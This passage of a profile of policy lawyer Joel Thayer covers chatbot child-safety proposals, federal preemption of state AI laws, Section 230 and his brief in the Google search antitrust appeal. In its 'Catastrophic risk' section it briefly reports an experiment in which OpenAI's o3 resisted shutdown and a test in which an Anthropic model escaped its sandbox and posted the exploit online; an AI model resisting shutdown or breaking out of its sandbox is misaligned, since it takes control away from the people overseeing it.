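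The plan is still milder than some of its rivals. The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban personalised chatbots for everyone under 18. The R Street Institute argued in *Beyond the Screen* that such a ban would widen gaps in achievement and opportunity. Burtell and Thayer would keep the chatbots available and let parents decide.

Thayer and Stacey Schieffelin, who chairs AFPI's women's initiative, made this case for a general audience in *It's 10 PM, Do You Know Where Your Children Are?*, a column for the conservative website *Townhall*. The column is undated but apparently appeared in early summer 2026. They urged parents to demand age verification, custodial accounts and more visibility from AI companies, but named no bill.

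The column is also less accurate. Thayer and Schieffelin wrote that chatbots had encouraged each of four children, including 13-year-old Juliana Peralta, to self-harm or commit suicide. In the July paper, Burtell and Thayer reported that Juliana's chatbot had suggested she speak to people in her life, though it also urged her to keep coming back and did not direct her to help when she talked of a suicide letter. That is a serious failure, but it is different from encouraging her to self-harm or commit suicide.

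### Federal and state rules

While Thayer was writing these papers, federal politicians were debating whether states should regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025). On 11 December, nine days after Thayer's House testimony, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered onerous.

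The order contains an exception for child safety, but the scope of that exception is disputed. Stanford CIS (2025), an internet law centre, took it as a signal that states could regulate chatbots' risks to children without angering the White House. The National Education Policy Center countered that the exception limits only what officials recommend to Congress and does not stop them from acting against states.

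The federal push to limit state AI laws continued in 2026. In March, the White House asked Congress for a single set of federal AI rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). In April, the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, and a court blocked enforcement within days, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft "Great American AI Act", which would restrict state regulation and require large developers to keep the government informed about their most advanced models, according to Novak's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* (2026).

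Thayer is not known to have commented on any of these measures. In his June 2025 article, published less than a week before the Senate vote, he did not mention the moratorium. His advice to the Senate on preemption that July concerned privacy law. AFPI has positions on AI, but his fellowship there does not mean he shares them.

Thayer probably wants states to keep some power to protect children from AI. In April he addressed his recommendations to Congress, but in July he and Burtell addressed theirs to "Congress and state legislatures". He would be unlikely to ask states for new chatbot laws if he wanted the federal government to take over the whole field. He had also spent the previous year defending a Texas statute. He could still support preempting states' other AI laws, such as Colorado's, on which he has said nothing.

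### Liability and Section 230

Whether Section 230 protects AI companies from suits over what their chatbots write is also unsettled. The statute covers information that comes from someone else, and a chatbot generates its own answers. Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote the law, thinks it does not apply, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI had not raised Section 230 as a defence in the suit against it.

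Thayer has not addressed the question in his AI papers or testimony, though he quoted from *Anderson*, a Section 230 case. He and Burtell also do not propose a new right to sue AI companies. His swimming pool comparison comes closest to a theory of liability, since it implies that a company should take precautions when it knows children will turn up. But he used it to justify registration and did not say what a company should owe a family after a death.

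### Catastrophic risk

Thayer wrote most directly about large-scale danger in an opinion article of 14 May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026). Addressing libertarians on the right, he called a "do nothing" policy on AI a dangerous one. He cited a 25 percent chance of human destruction, which he attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He also cited an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down, and a test in which Anthropic's Mythos model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and posted details of the exploit online. (At one point he calls Anthropic "Petitioner", a term from court papers, so he may have adapted the passage from a legal brief.)

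His proposed remedies are modest compared with these warnings. He asked for targeted rules on "transparency, accountability, and fair access" and ruled out heavy-handed regulation. Such rules would seem far too weak if he believed there was a one-in-four chance of extinction, so he was probably using the companies' own alarming words to show that they should not be left to regulate themselves.

He was more specific in August. He wrote that AI companies "can't even control the monster they created" and that the government should make sure the newest models' safeguards can withstand malicious users. He had mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he also wanted the government to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. These proposals deal mainly with people who misuse AI. He proposed nothing comparable for a model that resists human control, the danger in his two examples from May.

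The August paper also includes a poll in which 63 percent of American adults said AI was advancing too quickly. None of Thayer's recommendations in it would slow the development of frontier models, and several would speed up AI's use in medicine, farming and the military. A month later, Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) placed that essay amid a "frenzy of headlines" about AI safety. Thayer has made no known public comment on Amodei's call or the others that followed in the autumn.

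## Google's search monopoly and the AI market (2026)

Thayer proposed mild remedies for dangerous AI models but favors much stronger ones against Google's market power. On 4 August 2026, he told a federal appeals court that Google had paid for its AI business with the proceeds of an illegal search monopoly. In a later article for ProMarket, he called for Google to be broken up.

His co-author on both was Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Ramzanali was previously chief of staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden. Neither has said publicly how they came to work together, but Vanderbilt is the obvious link.

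Thayer's fellowship at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator probably began in the first half of 2026. The staff list on its *Our Approach* page, archived on 3 August 2025, includes Ramzanali but not Thayer. The undated announcement, *Sameera Fazili, Andrew Hammond, Kyla Scanlon, and Joel Thayer Join Vanderbilt Policy*, already mentions his AFPI post and seems to have been written after 2025 ended. It gives his subject as the First Amendment and social media regulation, so the Google brief was outside his assignment. Thayer and Ramzanali both filed in a personal capacity.

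Thayer and Ramzanali have different political backgrounds, but their joint filing against Google fits the case's bipartisan history. The Justice Department sued the company in 2020 under President Trump, took the case to trial under Biden and is defending its victory under Trump again. Thayer had also made a bipartisan filing before, with Jones in Texas, where they called themselves "Bipartisan Technology Scholars". In the Google filing, he and Ramzanali are "Bipartisan Technology Policy Experts".

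### The search case

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Google handled nearly 90 percent of American queries in 2020, and Microsoft's Bing, in second place, handled 6 percent. Google was paying Apple and other phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers more than $26 billion a year to be the exclusive default search engine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026).

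Defaults matter because a search engine improves by learning from what people type and click. The default engine gets most of the queries, so its results improve, it attracts more users and advertising, and it can then outbid rivals for the next default contracts. Mehta found that Google's contracts shut rivals out of about half the market and left them without enough data to catch up.

In September 2025, Judge Mehta ruled on remedies for Google's search monopoly. He refused the government's requests to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying to be the default search engine. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, including AI companies, and to supply them with search results and text ads for five years. Most of the judgment took effect in February 2026, and it runs for six years.

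Generative AI had a large part in this decision, and Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025) described its role as "sizable". Chatbots barely came up in the 2023 trial, but by 2025 Mehta thought they did some of the same work as search engines and were "a potential threat to Google's dominance". He was more willing to let the payments continue because AI companies were better able financially to compete than the existing search rivals.

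The judge also had other reasons. He refused to order the sale of Chrome because he found the link between Google's conduct and its monopoly too weak to justify one. He refused to ban the payments mainly because losing the money might hurt Google's partners and, through them, consumers. Ramzanali and Thayer wrote in ProMarket that AI's ability to discipline Google was "a central aspect" of his rationale, which is roughly right for the payments but overstates AI's role in the Chrome ruling.

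### The amicus brief

Thayer is counsel of record on the 34-page brief supporting the government in D.C. Circuit case No. 26-5023. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, gives the fullest account of the brief.

Thayer and Ramzanali's first argument was that Google's search monopoly supplied the cash, computing power and data for its AI work from 2011 to 2017. Google began a deep learning project in 2011 and had spent millions of dollars on computing for it by the end of 2012. It bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up, DNNresearch, for $44 million in 2013 and DeepMind for $650 million in 2014. In 2017 its staff published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models.

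Google paid for its AI research with money from search, but the history does not show how much of that money came from illegal contracts. Google already had 80 percent of American queries in 2009, and Mehta found that the contracts were not the "sole reason" it kept its monopoly. Google could probably have afforded DeepMind without them. The spending also did not guarantee a lead in AI, and the two authors accept that ChatGPT caught Google "flatfooted" in 2022.

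The appeals court may not need an exact figure. Under its 2001 decision against Microsoft, a remedy should deny a monopolist the "fruits" of its violation, and Mehta rejected Google's demand that he calculate the unlawful portion. But the fruits he identified were scale, revenue and freedom from competition in search. Counting Gemini, Google's AI model, as another fruit would extend his reasoning considerably.

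Next, Thayer and Ramzanali argued that the AI industry is already too concentrated to discipline anyone. They divided it into four layers and found one to three dominant suppliers in each of the lower three:

| Layer | Estimated shares | Google's position |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia has from 80 to more than 90 percent | Has begun selling its own AI chips to others |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of revenue | 15 percent |
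| AI models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88 percent of API revenue | 21 percent |

API revenue is what other companies pay to use a model inside their own software. The estimate is from December 2025, a long time ago in this market, and was made by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Menlo benefits if Anthropic looks successful, so any bias would probably understate Google's share.

Even if the figures are accurate, they only partly support the argument. By these figures, Google has 21 percent and OpenAI and Anthropic together have 67 percent, so at least one of the two is well ahead of Google. The market is concentrated, but its leaders include the kind of start-up that Mehta hoped would challenge Google.

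Consumer chatbots are better evidence for Thayer's argument. OpenAI announced in early August 2026 that ChatGPT had a billion monthly users, and Google announced the same for Gemini five days later. Thayer and Ramzanali attributed much of Google's quick rise to its control of distribution.

The top layer is the applications people use, and the brief describes how much of the route to them Google owns. Someone can use Google's AI in Chrome on a Google phone running Google's Android, connected through a Google router to a Google data centre filled with Google chips. This is essentially DPI's full-stack framework applied to AI.

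Google can also add AI to products that billions of people already use. Since 2024 it has placed AI Overviews, summaries written by Gemini, above its search results. Thayer and Ramzanali cited an estimate by the analytics firm Similarweb that 43 percent of Google searches in May 2026 included one. As PPC Land pointed out, another firm, Adthena, found them in only 18 percent of American searches in June, and neither firm has explained the gap. Even at 18 percent, the summaries would reach an audience that a start-up would find hard to match. But both figures measure how often Google shows a summary, not how many people would choose Gemini over a rival.

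Google also earns money from its competitors. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers of computing power, and OpenAI uses Google Cloud. "Google wins either way," Ramzanali and Thayer wrote. That is true of Google's AI investments, but less so of search, the subject of the case. If people took their questions to Claude or ChatGPT, Google would lose search advertising revenue, and income from cloud customers might not make up for it. In the first quarter of 2026, Google Cloud brought in $20 billion of the $109.9 billion in revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

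Thayer and Ramzanali argued that entering a new market does not legally excuse a monopoly in an old one. They borrowed a comparison from the FTC's case against Meta. If the only supermarket in town starts selling pet food, it will compete with Petco, but people still cannot do their weekly grocery shopping at Petco. The FTC lost that case at trial, but the loss does not defeat the principle, because Mehta has already found that Google has a monopoly.

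The comparison has two problems. Mehta found Google liable and then considered AI in choosing a remedy, so he did not excuse Google because of AI. Chatbots also compete with Google more directly than a pet shop competes with a grocer, because they answer some of the questions people would otherwise have typed into Google, though how many they will take over is uncertain.

The brief is stronger on Apple. Google is allowed to keep paying Apple roughly $20 billion a year for default placement in Safari, as long as the arrangement is not exclusive. In January 2026, four months after Mehta's ruling, the companies announced that Gemini would power Apple's assistant, Siri. Thayer and Ramzanali saw them repeating the tactic of buying distribution before rivals could, this time in AI, where competition was supposed to limit Google's power.

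In the search deal Google pays Apple, but Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for the model. Apple may simply have picked the supplier it preferred, but the search payments give it a large financial reason to stay on good terms with Google, and rival models do not reach Siri's users.

Thayer and Ramzanali asked the court to throw out the remedy as too weak. Mehta had said judges should approach these decisions with "a healthy dose of judicial humility", and they replied that a humble judge applies the law and does not predict where AI is going. Their reply is well put but incomplete, because a remedy is meant to prevent another monopoly, so a court choosing one has to consider the future. They also make a prediction themselves when they claim that competition from AI cannot restrain Google.

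### The appeal

Google is asking the D.C. Circuit to reverse the entire judgment. It mainly argues that it won its defaults with the best product and the best price, and that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Google's partners told the court that they preferred its search engine, but the government responds that they formed this preference while Google's contracts were holding rivals back. Bing offers some support for the government's view. It is the default in Microsoft's browser on Windows desktops, and Mehta found that the extra queries had helped it nearly match Google's quality there.

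Google also says Mehta should have established how much ground rivals would have gained without the illegal contracts before he made it share data. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contended in a brief supporting Google that forced sharing has no causal connection to the violations and extends to generative AI markets in which no court has found wrongdoing. The concern about AI markets is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to Thayer's position than to Mehta's order, because Thayer wants a search remedy tough enough to limit Google's power in AI. The U.S. Department of Justice replied that Google itself had proposed covering AI products in the ban on exclusive contracts, and that the Microsoft remedy also reached technologies outside the original violation.

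In its appeal, the government asks for less than Thayer does. It seeks the ban on Google paying to be the default but does not challenge Mehta's refusal to order the sale of Chrome. The states suing alongside it also want the ban, arguing that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The appeals court is therefore unlikely to order the breakup that Ramzanali and Thayer called for in ProMarket, "whether that be the search service that underpinned its AI development or other products".

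Trial judges have also been reluctant to order breakups. After a Virginia judge left Google's advertising technology business intact, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported that the Justice Department and the FTC had failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies.

The government also views AI differently from the two men supporting it. It accepts that chatbots may threaten Google's dominance and argues that the court should act before Google can use its monopoly profits to stop them. This argument for a payment ban is more persuasive because it holds even if Mehta was right about AI. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, cited the Siri deal to argue for the same remedy in a brief filed the same week as Thayer's. The group describes its brief in *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies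 Must Be Strengthened* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its final brief on 21 October 2026. Google and the government had jointly asked the court to prioritize the appeal and hear argument as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The American Economic Liberties Project expected argument in early 2027, but no date has been reported. Meanwhile, the two sides are disputing in Mehta's court how to carry out the existing order.

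### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

Twelve days before he filed the brief, Thayer defended a bill that would restrict Google and its peers without a monopoly trial. ITIF's *Would AICOA Help or Hurt Innovation and Consumer Choice?* (2026) records an online debate on 23 July over whether the American Innovation and Choice Online Act "undermines American innovation and choice". Thayer argued that it does not, against Joseph Coniglio, who runs ITIF's competition policy project.

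Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had reintroduced the bill in June, revising a version that stalled in 2022. It would cover Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026), which is critical of the bill. It would limit practices such as tying one product to another and self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of businesses that depend on it. Supporters expect more competition and choice, while critics say the bill would make popular services work less well together and discourage companies from improving them.

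The bill could matter for AI because Google puts Gemini's summaries above links to other websites, which looks like self-preferencing. Google could reply that a summary is simply part of a search engine. The bill's speed would also appeal to anyone who shares Thayer's view of Google, since the search case is six years old and still on appeal.

Opponents object that the bill selects companies by revenue and number of users, without requiring proof that they dominate a market. ITIF's *Coalition Urges Congress to Reject AICOA* (2026) announced a letter against the bill from more than 30 organisations and individuals, led by ITIF and ACT, Thayer's former employer. The objection is awkward for Thayer because DPI says it focuses on "actual competitive harms" and he prefers narrow privacy bills. But he had also told the Senate that a broad privacy law needs competition rules, and this bill would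 supply some of them.
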